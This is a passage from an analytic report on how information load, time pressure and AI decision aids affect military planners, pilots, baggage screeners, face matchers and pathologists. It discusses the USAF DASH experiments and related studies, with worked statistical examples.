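People also find it hard to ignore information once they have it. Mary Omodei and colleagues (2005) concluded this from experiments with another fire simulation, in which people with fuller information sometimes controlled the fires less well. The researchers proposed that people feel they should use every resource they have, including information, and take on more than they can handle. A chief with a detailed view of each crew may start directing crews one by one and lose track of where the whole fire is heading. This explanation fits the results, but fewer studies have tested it directly than have tested the effects of delay.

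In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of overload among real military staff. They analysed emails sent during a two-week exercise involving a division headquarters and two brigades, and measured how well each person understood the situation. People who sent messages to many colleagues tended to understand it less well. Writing emails may have left them less time to follow events, or people who were confused may have written more emails to find out what was going on, so the result doesn't show that sharing information made them worse informed.

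Mathematical models can include both the benefits and costs of sharing. RAND's *Information Sharing Among Military Headquarters*, by a joint American and British team, does this for commanders who work together on an urgent task. It measures uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

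The entropy is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0.47 bits when one has a 90% chance. A useful message lowers the entropy on average. The model also accounts for the burden of information that commanders don't need.

Entropy is convenient because the analyst can calculate it without knowing what is at stake, but for the same reason it can't measure how useful a report is to a decision. When the convoy commander already thinks there is only a 2% chance of mines, the drone's report still reduces uncertainty on average, but it can't change the choice of road. A headquarters that tries to remove as much uncertainty as possible could spend hours on questions whose answers can't change its decisions.

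### Frequent updates and random variation

More frequent updates can make decisions worse even when people have plenty of time to read them. Nicholas Lurie and Jayashankar Swaminathan (2009) ran four experiments in which people managed a stock of goods without knowing how much customers would buy. When demand varied at random, people who received more frequent feedback did worse. They gave too much weight to the latest figures and compared too few periods.

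Short periods are harder to interpret because random variation can hide a real change. Suppose a unit's average ammunition use rises by one crate a day, but use on any one day varies around the average with a standard deviation of ten crates. A supply officer can compare single days, weeks or four-week periods:

| Periods compared | Real increase in the average | Standard deviation of the random difference | Chance that use appears to fall |
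|---|---|---|---|
| One day and the next | 1 crate | 14.1 crates | 47% |
| One week and the next | 7 crates | 5.3 crates | 10% |
| Four weeks and the next four | 28 crates | 2.7 crates | Almost zero |

An officer who looks at the change since yesterday will get the direction wrong almost half the time. The daily figures are still useful if the officer averages them over a week, so the problem is reacting to each one separately.

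People may also feel tempted to act on each new figure. Suppose now that use is steady at an average of 100 crates a day, with the same random variation. An officer who supplies 100 crates every day will be wrong by about 8 crates on average. An officer who supplies whatever the unit used the day before will be wrong by about 11, because yesterday's random variation adds to today's. The second officer works harder and uses fresher information, but makes errors about 40% larger.

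This problem was much smaller for the F-15 pilots. A jet moves three kilometres in ten seconds, far more than the error in a radar position, so almost all of the difference between two updates is real movement. The supply officer would also want daily figures if an attack might suddenly double the demand for ammunition, because waiting four weeks would then do far more harm than reacting to a few false alarms. How often people should get updates therefore depends on how quickly the situation changes, how much random variation there is, and how much harm a late reaction would do.

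Combat is very different from stock management, and a commander can often ask for the reasons behind a figure. But headquarters staff face the same statistical problem when they watch hourly counts of attacks or broken-down vehicles, and a live display makes it easier to react to each count.

### More confident but no more accurate

Extra information can also make people think they understand a case better than they do. Stuart Oskamp showed this in 1965 with 32 judges, a mix of clinical psychologists and psychology students. They read a real man's case history in four stages, which began with a short description and went on to cover his childhood, education, and later life. After each stage they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely they were to be right. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

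| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 23% | 39% |
| 3 | 28% | 46% |
| 4 | 28% | 53% |

By the end, the judges expected to be right roughly twice as often as they were. They also changed fewer answers as they read more, which suggests they were fitting new facts to opinions they had already formed.

Oskamp used only one case, and the judges were never in a hurry. The life story may not have contained the answers. If so, good judges should have noticed that the later pages weren't helping and kept their confidence where it was.

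Later research supports his main finding. Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie (2008) reported three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. They argued that people don't allow for their limited ability to combine many facts. The pattern doesn't always hold, since a single decisive fact, such as a pilot's reply on the radio, can greatly improve accuracy and justify much more confidence.

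Overconfidence affects when an operator stops looking for information. Under Cohen and colleagues' quick test, an officer should think further when the situation is uncertain. But an officer who has read ten weak reports that seem to agree may no longer feel uncertain, and may skip a check that would have exposed a mistake.

A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 shows that operators can watch a target for hours and still misjudge it. American personnel followed a white car for about eight hours before the strike, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the strike for the Air Force, blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The personnel watched the video believing that the driver was probably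 preparing an attack, so ordinary errands looked suspicious.

### AI summaries for command posts

Some armed forces now hope that AI can reduce how much their people have to read. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) argues that AI gives commanders a better picture of events and speeds up operations, but also invents information and misclassifies things. Mackiewicz wants people to verify the facts before any lethal action.

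Mackiewicz supports his warning with a list of past incidents, which can show that errors happen but not how often, or whether staff without AI would have made fewer. It is also hard to separate the machine's part in these incidents from the human part. He attributes the Kabul strike to automated analysis of the car's movements, while Said's account puts much more emphasis on how people interpreted what they saw. A summary that described the same errands in the same suspicious terms might not have helped.

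Suppose the officer with 20 messages and 60 seconds has an AI system that condenses all 20 into a paragraph. The paragraph takes 20 seconds to read and includes the decisive fact 90% of the time. The officer's chance of seeing that fact in time rises from 30% to at least 90%, with 40 seconds left to open some of the original messages. With four minutes, the officer could read every message in 200 seconds and be sure to find the fact, so relying on the summary alone would be worse.

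The 90% figure is the one an army would need to know, and it probably varies by kind of fact. A summary can easily keep what many messages repeat, such as the location of the main enemy force, and drop a detail that appears only once. That detail may be what should change the decision, such as a report that a hospital has moved into a building on the target list. An exercise could measure the risk by hiding a few such facts among ordinary messages and counting how many reach the commander with and without the summaries.

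## Planning tools that produce options in seconds

An AI summary gives an officer less to read, but the officer still has to come up with a plan. Planning tools do part of that work, and some now return a list of plans in less than ten seconds. Whether the final decision improves depends on what the tool leaves out and how people use the list.

### How a planning tool finds a plan

A planning tool needs goals, resources and constraints. For an air strike, the goals might be a list of targets in order of importance, and the resources might be the available aircraft, weapons and fuel. Hard constraints are conditions that every plan must meet, such as using a warhead that can penetrate a bunker. Soft constraints are preferences, such as saving fuel, that affect a plan's score. The tool generates combinations, discards any that break a hard constraint, scores the others and lists the best.

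Computers are useful for planning because the number of combinations quickly becomes too large for a person to check. There are 40,320 ways to assign eight aircraft to eight targets, one to each. A person who checked one every ten seconds would need 112 hours, while a computer that checked a million a second would need 0.04 seconds. Large problems have too many combinations even for a computer to check, so many tools use shortcuts that find good plans but not necessarily the best one.

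The tool can discard a plan only for breaking a constraint it has. In this invented example, it ranks three aircraft by how soon they can attack a target under thick cloud:

| Aircraft | Time to target | Weapon guidance | Rank without a cloud constraint | Rank with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | Camera | 1 | Discarded |
| B | 14 minutes | Laser | 2 | Discarded |
| C | 25 minutes | Satellite | 3 | 1 |

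Constraints often rule out the quickest or cheapest options, so a planning tool that leaves one out can rank bad plans first and the only workable plan last. A longer list may not help, because every plan on it can have the same flaw. A constraint may be missing because the designer never thought of it, the tool has no weather data, or the tool treats an uncertain forecast as a fact.

### Airline pilots and a poor suggested route

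Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what pilots do when a tool makes that last mistake. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used a program that showed the weather on a map and calculated the time and fuel for any route. In each of four problems, the pilot had to decide what the aircraft should do about bad weather ahead.

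The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program. With the sketching version, pilots drew a route point by point and the program worked out the details. The on-request version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had all these features and also suggested a route at the start of each problem.

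For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather that made the program's suggested route a poor one. The program did not account for uncertainty in the forecast and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, which could have grown and merged. A route further west was better. For a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, the program's route was reasonable, though it passed closer to a storm than some pilots liked. The table shows how many pilots out of ten did each thing.

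| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicago: chose the same route as the program | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| San Antonio: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| San Antonio: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On the Chicago flight, six of the pilots who sketched their routes stayed farther from the storm. To sketch the route, they had to zoom in and choose the next leg at a point near the storm, which led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine.

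In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out another direction, so the results do not fit the simple explanation that pilots with a suggestion stop looking for alternatives. However, they tended not to consider whether the storms would behave as forecast. Several rejected the western route because it had moderate turbulence near the end, then took the program's route by default. This is close to elimination by aspects, the strategy of dropping an option because it fails on one attribute. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

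The number of pilots who chose the poor route is weaker evidence than how they reasoned. Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for that number. With ten pilots per group, a gap at least as large as one against four would occur about 30% of the time even if the version made no difference.

Taking away the suggestions would have caused other problems. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, four of the ten pilots who sketched their routes went south of a storm. The southern route used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than the northern one. Three of the ten had not looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot drew a route all the way round the storms that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

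The researchers suggested that the program could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them, or alert pilots when a route passed too close to a developing storm. They also warned that pilots might concentrate on the routes shown and miss a better one. Their experiment tested neither design.

### A strike plan with 90 seconds left

Layton and colleagues varied the tool and not the time available. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) instead varied the time and kept the tool the same. Participants matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions using a program with an automatic matching button. The button produced a plan that met the hard constraints, on warheads and navigation equipment, but reflected only a few other criteria, so a person could usually improve on it.

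Participants had five minutes for each of two scenarios. One ran without interruption, but in the other, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving participants 90 seconds to replan. The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The new orders doubled the odds of heavier use of the button (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). If half the participants would normally have used it at least once, doubling the odds would raise that to two-thirds. Performance did not change significantly, nor did the frequency of three common action sequences, such as browsing the missiles, evaluating one and selecting it.

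Participants asked for more help, but these results do not establish that time pressure was the reason. The new orders also gave them a second planning problem, and some might have pressed the button again even with another five minutes. In the first three and a half minutes, when the two scenarios made similar demands, use of the button did not differ significantly. With only 16 people, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate change in strategy or performance. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that performance may have stayed stable because the pressure was too mild to do harm or because the extra automated help made up for it.

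Participants' comments afterwards suggest that a tool is not much use to people who haven't decided beforehand when to use it. Some had refused to use it because they knew its plans were imperfect and thought they could do better. Several realised later that they should have used it after the new orders, but said they had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The person with the best score in the high-pressure scenario accepted the automatic plan as good enough, then spent his remaining time changing the assignment of a pair of missiles.

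### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested much faster tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The sprints are part of a programme to modernise command and control.

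The first DASH sprint took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. Executive Gov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* reports that crews worked through one scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them. The Air Force claimed that crews planned seven times as fast with the tools and made no more mistakes than without them. Practice could account for part of that gain, since the crews always used the tools second. In Boussemart and colleagues' experiment, participants did better in whichever scenario came second.

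In the summer of 2025, DASH-2 focused on choosing the best available weapon system for each target. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the modernisation programme, said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The reporter calculated that the tools were 400 times as fast per plan. But *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the increase in speed at 16-fold. The two figures are probably based on different comparisons, so neither should be quoted without explaining what was compared.

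Descriptions of the tools' accuracy also seem to conflict. The official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), describes it as "on par with human performance." Claude told reporters that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable." As an example of a subtle error, he described a plan that failed to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. He said that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to check the plans.

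Both statements can be true, because people also produce plans that would not work. A tool that is as accurate as the staff can still give people many more errors to find, because it produces more plans. If 70% of plans are viable whoever makes them, three plans from the staff will include about one bad one, and ten from a tool will include about three. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of those were viable, each tool would have produced more than 1,800 bad solutions.

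The 70% figure comes from Henley's account of one case and may not apply to either of those two tools. A single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations therefore had a common cause, as when a missing constraint affects every plan on a list. Developers can remove many such errors with one correction, but until someone finds the cause, asking the tool for ten more plans will probably repeat the same mistakes.

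### DASH-3 and its 97% figure

In the next experiment, held in September 2025, military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

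The comparison put people at several disadvantages, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave participants an hour to solve them under stress. Most had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how often experienced planners produce workable plans for familiar missions.

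People and tools received the same briefing material, about 20 pages that included tables of missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered it. But the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and converted all the text into a form its software could use. Some of the gap might disappear if people had equally well-organised reference tables, and some might reappear if the tool had to work from messy data in a real operation. A group of planners with good tables but no AI would have helped separate the effect of the tables from the effect of the AI.

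Reporting only the best tool's score also makes AI look better than a typical tool's score would. Six companies and an in-house Air Force team took part, but Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans. Suppose that six tools are equally good, that 85% of their plans are viable in the long run, and that judges score 30 plans from each. The best of the six will score about 93% on average by luck alone. That much luck couldn't explain a gap of 97% against 48%, but it could easily make the winner look several points better than it is. An air force can reasonably choose the best tool and ignore the others if it tests the winner again on new problems.

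It is also unclear how much progress DASH-3 made on the kind of error Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, in which AI invents facts or gets them wrong. But a plan with no factual errors can still fail if it ignores cloud. The 97% score may not hold when weather determines which sensors work.

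Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Still, the result is good evidence that software can help people handle unfamiliar problems when they have a lot of data and little time. It is weaker evidence that the same tools would beat experienced crews at their usual work.

### Chains of tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment, called MASH, that linked tools from different companies. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the forces that could do it, and a third added anything else the plan needed, such as supporting aircraft. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the crews as expert evaluators who looked for limits in the tools' logic and gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. The researcher who led the work said the number and quality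 of plans rose in the second week, but Henley gives no viability rates.

Linking tools can compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right 91% of the time. At 90% each, that falls to 73%. The last tool may also make an earlier mistake harder to see. If the second tool chooses an unsuitable aircraft, the third will still assign it a tanker, an escort and a timetable, and the result will look like a complete plan.

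In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said analysis was continuing but early trends again showed much faster decisions. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could complete five or six with the tool. His account covers only his own team, which had also had a week's practice.

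Another round followed in July 2026, with a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew, and the organisers collected data on the crew's workload. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed combination of people and machines can free some of an operator's mental capacity (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). That will improve decisions only if operators use the spare capacity to examine the plans and aren't just given more tasks.

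### What people did with the machine's plans

Most of the published DASH figures measure how fast people and machines produced plans and how many of those plans were viable. In an operation, somebody also has to choose a plan, notice what is wrong with it and correct it. Researchers may have data on this, because in DASH-2 they compared crews working with and without the tools and collected information on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. But Henley's accounts of DASH-2 and DASH-3 do not report how often people picked a viable plan, rejected a good one or repaired a bad one.

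In an invented example, an officer reviews a tool's plans one by one. The officer rejects 60% of the bad plans and 20% of the good ones, and replaces each rejected plan with one of their own. As in DASH-3, 48% of the officer's own plans are viable.

| Viable plans from the tool alone | Good plans the officer accepts | Good plans the officer adds | Viable plans after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 15% | 71% |
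| 97% | 78% | 10% | 88% |

The officer's review makes almost no difference with the weaker tool. It makes the results clearly worse with the stronger one, because the officer rejects many more good plans than bad ones. If the officer could spot every bad plan without rejecting any good ones, the review would raise the stronger tool's score from 97% to more than 98%. The value of a human check therefore depends on how well people tell good plans from bad ones and on what they do after rejecting one. The scores of 97% and 48% don't measure either.

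Viability is also a low standard, because two plans may both work even though one exposes a tanker crew to much more danger. One DASH-3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the tools' outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. People may well finish such a plan faster than they could write one from scratch. But some of the pilots in Layton and colleagues' study who received a poor starting point kept it after looking at alternatives. A useful trial would give some crews the tool's plan at once and others the same plan only after they had sketched their own, then compare the plans they finally chose.

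### How much time one fast step saves

In the framework the Air Force uses, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

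times as fast. If all 13 steps took equal time and one became instantaneous, p would be 1/13 and the process would be 13/12, or 1.08, times as fast. The saving would be 7.7% of the total time. The steps probably don't take equal time, so the table also shows larger shares. It uses a factor of 19 for the fall from 19 minutes to one minute in DASH-3.

| Share of total time taken by the step | Time saved if it is 19 times as fast | Time saved if it is instantaneous | Maximum overall speed-up |
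|---|---|---|---|
| 1/13 (7.7%) | 7.3% | 7.7% | 1.08 times |
| 25% | 23.7% | 25% | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 47.4% | 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 75.8% | 80% | 5 times |

Making a tool even faster soon stops being worthwhile. If the step it speeds up originally took half the total time, making that step instantaneous instead of 19 times as fast saves less than 3% more of the original total. Developers would do better to speed up another step, or to use the tool's extra seconds to check more constraints.

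By the same law, if Sochia's team really completed five taskings in the time of one, the steps that the tools sped up must previously have taken at least 80% of the team's time. If all 13 steps were equally long, three of them would take only 23% of the time, and making those three instantaneous would make the process only about 1.3 times as fast. So either the steps that the tools sped up take far longer than the others, or a "tasking" covers only part of the full process, or the team spent less time on other work, possibly including checking.

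The extra work a planning tool creates can cancel the time it saves. A process with 13 steps of 19 minutes each takes a little over four hours, and a tool that does one step in a minute saves 18 minutes. If the tool produces ten plans and the staff spend an extra two minutes checking each, the checking adds 20 minutes and they finish later than before. Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps follow one another. When steps overlap, a faster plan may not start the mission any sooner, because crews may still be waiting for aircraft to refuel.

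The saving is much larger when only one step has to be repeated. Suppose an attack closes an airfield while aircraft are on their way back to it with 25 minutes of fuel. The staff already know the commander's aims, the aircraft and the other airfields, so they mainly have to work out where each aircraft should land. If that takes 19 minutes, they have six left to check the plan and redirect the aircraft, but if a tool does it in one minute, they have 24.

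## Following a decision aid when time is short

Air force staff with 24 minutes to check a rerouting plan have time to question it, but a baggage screener with five seconds for an X-ray image may have to choose between searching it properly and accepting the computer's result. Researchers have studied such choices by giving people a decision aid and varying how long they have to decide, to find out whether hurried people follow the aid more and whether they accept more of its errors.

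Hurried people can accept more of an aid's errors and still make fewer mistakes overall. In an invented example, a screener with plenty of time judges 80% of images correctly without the aid and accepts the aid's verdict unchecked on 30%. A deadline lowers the screener's own accuracy to 65% and raises unchecked acceptance to 70%. The table shows the results for 1,000 images, assuming the screener can't tell which verdicts are wrong.

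| Aid's accuracy | Result | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Correct decisions | 845 | 860 |
| 95% | Aid errors that get through, out of 50 | 22 | 40 |
| 60% | Correct decisions | 740 | 615 |
| 60% | Aid errors that get through, out of 400 | 176 | 322 |

Under a deadline, screeners follow the aid more and their own accuracy falls. With the better aid, the net effect is higher overall accuracy, but almost twice as many of the aid's errors get through, which matters if the screener is there to catch them. With the worse aid, overall accuracy falls and more of the aid's errors get through.

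### Looking for targets with a simulated drone

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied an aid's reliability and the time people had to search for targets in a simulated drone task. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, much as Boussemart and colleagues' strike planners used their automatic button more after late orders. Greater dependence improved results when the aid was highly reliable and harmed them when it was not.

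Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe a related experiment that Rice and Keller also published in 2009. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to comply, and their results equalled or exceeded the aid's. Those who did better than the aid must have corrected more of its errors than they added of their own, since always complying would only have matched its results.

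Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might be used to stop people relying too little on very good aids. This seems wasteful, because an organisation that trusts an aid enough to do this could instead tell people to follow it, without making their own judgment worse.

Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, as one would expect, because people can find an obvious target even in a hurry and so gain little from the aid.

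### Five seconds for a suitcase

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tested an aid that was no better than many of its users. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. They saw each image in full for a fifth of a second and then had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of it they searched. In half the trials, the aid, which was right 85% of the time, first showed a red signal for a threat or a green one for no threat.

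The shorter time limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. Averaged over both limits, the aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. The researchers found no evidence that hurried participants depended more on the aid. They point out that the experiments that did find more dependence had much tighter limits.

They also calculated signal detection scores, using a measure of sensitivity closely related to d′. The table's scores for people are averages across the trials with and without the aid.

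| | Sensitivity | Response criterion |
|---|---|---|
| People with 10 seconds | 2.81 | −0.24 |
| People with 5 seconds | 1.96 | −0.05 |
| Aid alone | 2.59 | −0.56 |

With ten seconds, people told dangerous luggage from harmless luggage better than the aid did, so they had little reason to follow it. With five seconds, they did clearly worse than the aid, so following it more might have helped, but they didn't follow it more. They also became less ready to report a threat and missed more weapons. Some of these misses may have been unfinished searches, because under the instructions, giving no answer in time counted as "no threat".

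A hurried screener could reasonably spend less time on images the aid marks green (no weapon) and more on those it marks red (weapon), because the green signals are more often right. In each block of 60 images, half of which contained a weapon, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so 22 of its 23 green signals were right (96%), but only 29 of its 37 red ones (78%). Participants did stop searching harmless bags sooner when they had the aid. An airport might still forbid screeners to spend less time on green images, because one missed weapon can do far more harm than many unnecessary searches.

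### Advice before or after a person's own look

In two further X-ray experiments, published in 2022, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds per image and tested a highly reliable aid and a less reliable one. In the first experiment, people saw the aid's recommendation before they inspected the image. The shorter limit harmed performance with or without an aid. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rieger and Manzey's participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations.

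In the second experiment, the aid gave its verdict after the inspection, and the shorter time limit harmed only the people who worked without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall results in either experiment, although Rice and colleagues had found an improvement. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, then tested people who searched for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure again reduced sensitivity when people worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People uncovered less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they accepted its verdicts without checking them thoroughly. The combined sensitivity of person and aid was always lower than the aid's own, so people were also wrongly overruling the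 aid in some cases.

However, asking people to answer before they see the advice takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) measured how much. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. For each alien, an AI had a 60% chance of recommending the best medicine, a 20% chance of recommending an acceptable but inferior one, and a 20% chance of recommending a wrong one. Participants scored 1 point for the best medicine and half a point for an inferior one. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown for each alien, although participants could overrun it.

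The table gives average results from the first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the clock. "Poor advice taken" is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that matched the participant's final answer.

| | Score without clock | Score with clock | Seconds without clock | Seconds with clock | Poor advice taken without clock | Poor advice taken with clock |
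|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 0.59 | 63 | 41 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 | 0.72 | 48 | 39 | 51% | 56% |
| Own answer first | 0.75 | 0.75 | 65 | 56 | 37% | 42% |

At these speeds, a person under time pressure who sees the advice first would treat about 7.7 aliens in five minutes and earn 5.5 points, compared with 5.4 aliens and 4.0 points for a person who answers before seeing it. Showing the advice first is therefore better when a queue is waiting, although it loses more points to mistakes (2.2 against 1.3). Answering first looks safer when the number of cases is fixed and each one matters a great deal, but its lead in average score was small enough to be due to chance.

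The rise from 51% to 56% in poor advice followed was not statistically significant. People who had worked with the clock stayed fast after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked either with or without the clock for the whole session. In that experiment, people who saw the advice first followed significantly more poor advice under time pressure.

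This is good evidence that a deadline can make people accept more poor recommendations. But half of those recommendations were for medicines that worked, and some participants may have knowingly settled for half a point so they could move on. Individual habits also mattered, as people who accepted many poor recommendations in the first half of a session tended to do the same in the second.

Extra time can make people either more or less likely to follow an aid's advice. Rastogi and colleagues, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, found that people with more time moved away from an AI's recommendation and closer to what they knew themselves. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make their final decision. These participants had already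 given their own answer, so the extra time let them reconsider it.

Both results could reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer and move away from it only with effort. Under time pressure, people would stay near the AI's answer if it came first, or near their own if that came first, even when the AI is right. This explanation combines results from different tasks, so it needs a direct test. Cao and colleagues also varied how long people could study the problem before giving their first answer, and the effect depended on the task.

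### Matching faces in two seconds

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as an officer does at passport control. The photographs stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then answered again without seeing the photographs again. The researchers told participants, correctly, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. People take five to six seconds on average in similar tests without a limit, so a two-second limit puts most people under pressure and a ten-second limit probably affects few.

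Hua and colleagues report the accuracy of the final answers and the average accuracy of first and final answers together. We can calculate the accuracy of the first, unaided answers from these two figures. With two seconds, for example, the overall average was 70.2% and the final accuracy was 77.6%, so the unaided accuracy was 2 × 70.2 − 77.6 = 62.8%. The table also compares people's improvement with the improvement they would have made by always following the system.

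| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Improvement (points) | Improvement from always following (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 29.5 | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 26.8 | 51% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 24.7 | 49% |

The system helped people most when they had only two seconds. They changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs at that limit, compared with 14.8% at ten seconds, but they captured about half of the possible gain at every time limit. Hurried people made more mistakes in their first answers, so they disagreed with a good system more often and had more chances to switch. Much of the extra reliance therefore seems to reflect weaker first judgments rather than a greater willingness to defer to the system.

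The researchers had also predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors per person at each time limit, or 258 for the whole group, too few to detect a modest change. When it was wrong, people's accuracy fell between their first and final answers by 44% of its starting value with two seconds, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The larger falls at the shorter limits may mean that hurry makes people accept more errors, but they could easily be due to chance. The figures are better evidence that people abandon many correct answers even with plenty of time to look.

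People switched their answer to match the system on about 30% of pairs when they had called their first answer a guess, and on about 7% when they had answered "definitely". Both rates were nearly the same whether the system was right or wrong, which suggests that people were responding to their own doubts rather than to signs of a mistake in the advice.

Hua and colleagues had first run the experiment with another set of faces. The results followed the same pattern but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The researchers think the faces were too easy. That is plausible, but the later result is still less secure than if the first attempt had succeeded. Border officers also have an advantage over these participants, because they can look at the traveller again after seeing the machine's result.

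### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Most of these experiments tested members of the public or novices. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the same images and an AI's prediction for each. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

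The researchers measured how much weight people put on the advice with the formula

weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The weight is 0 for a pathologist who keeps their first estimate and 1 for one who adopts the AI's. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. This difference was statistically significant but small. In the example, it would move the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%.

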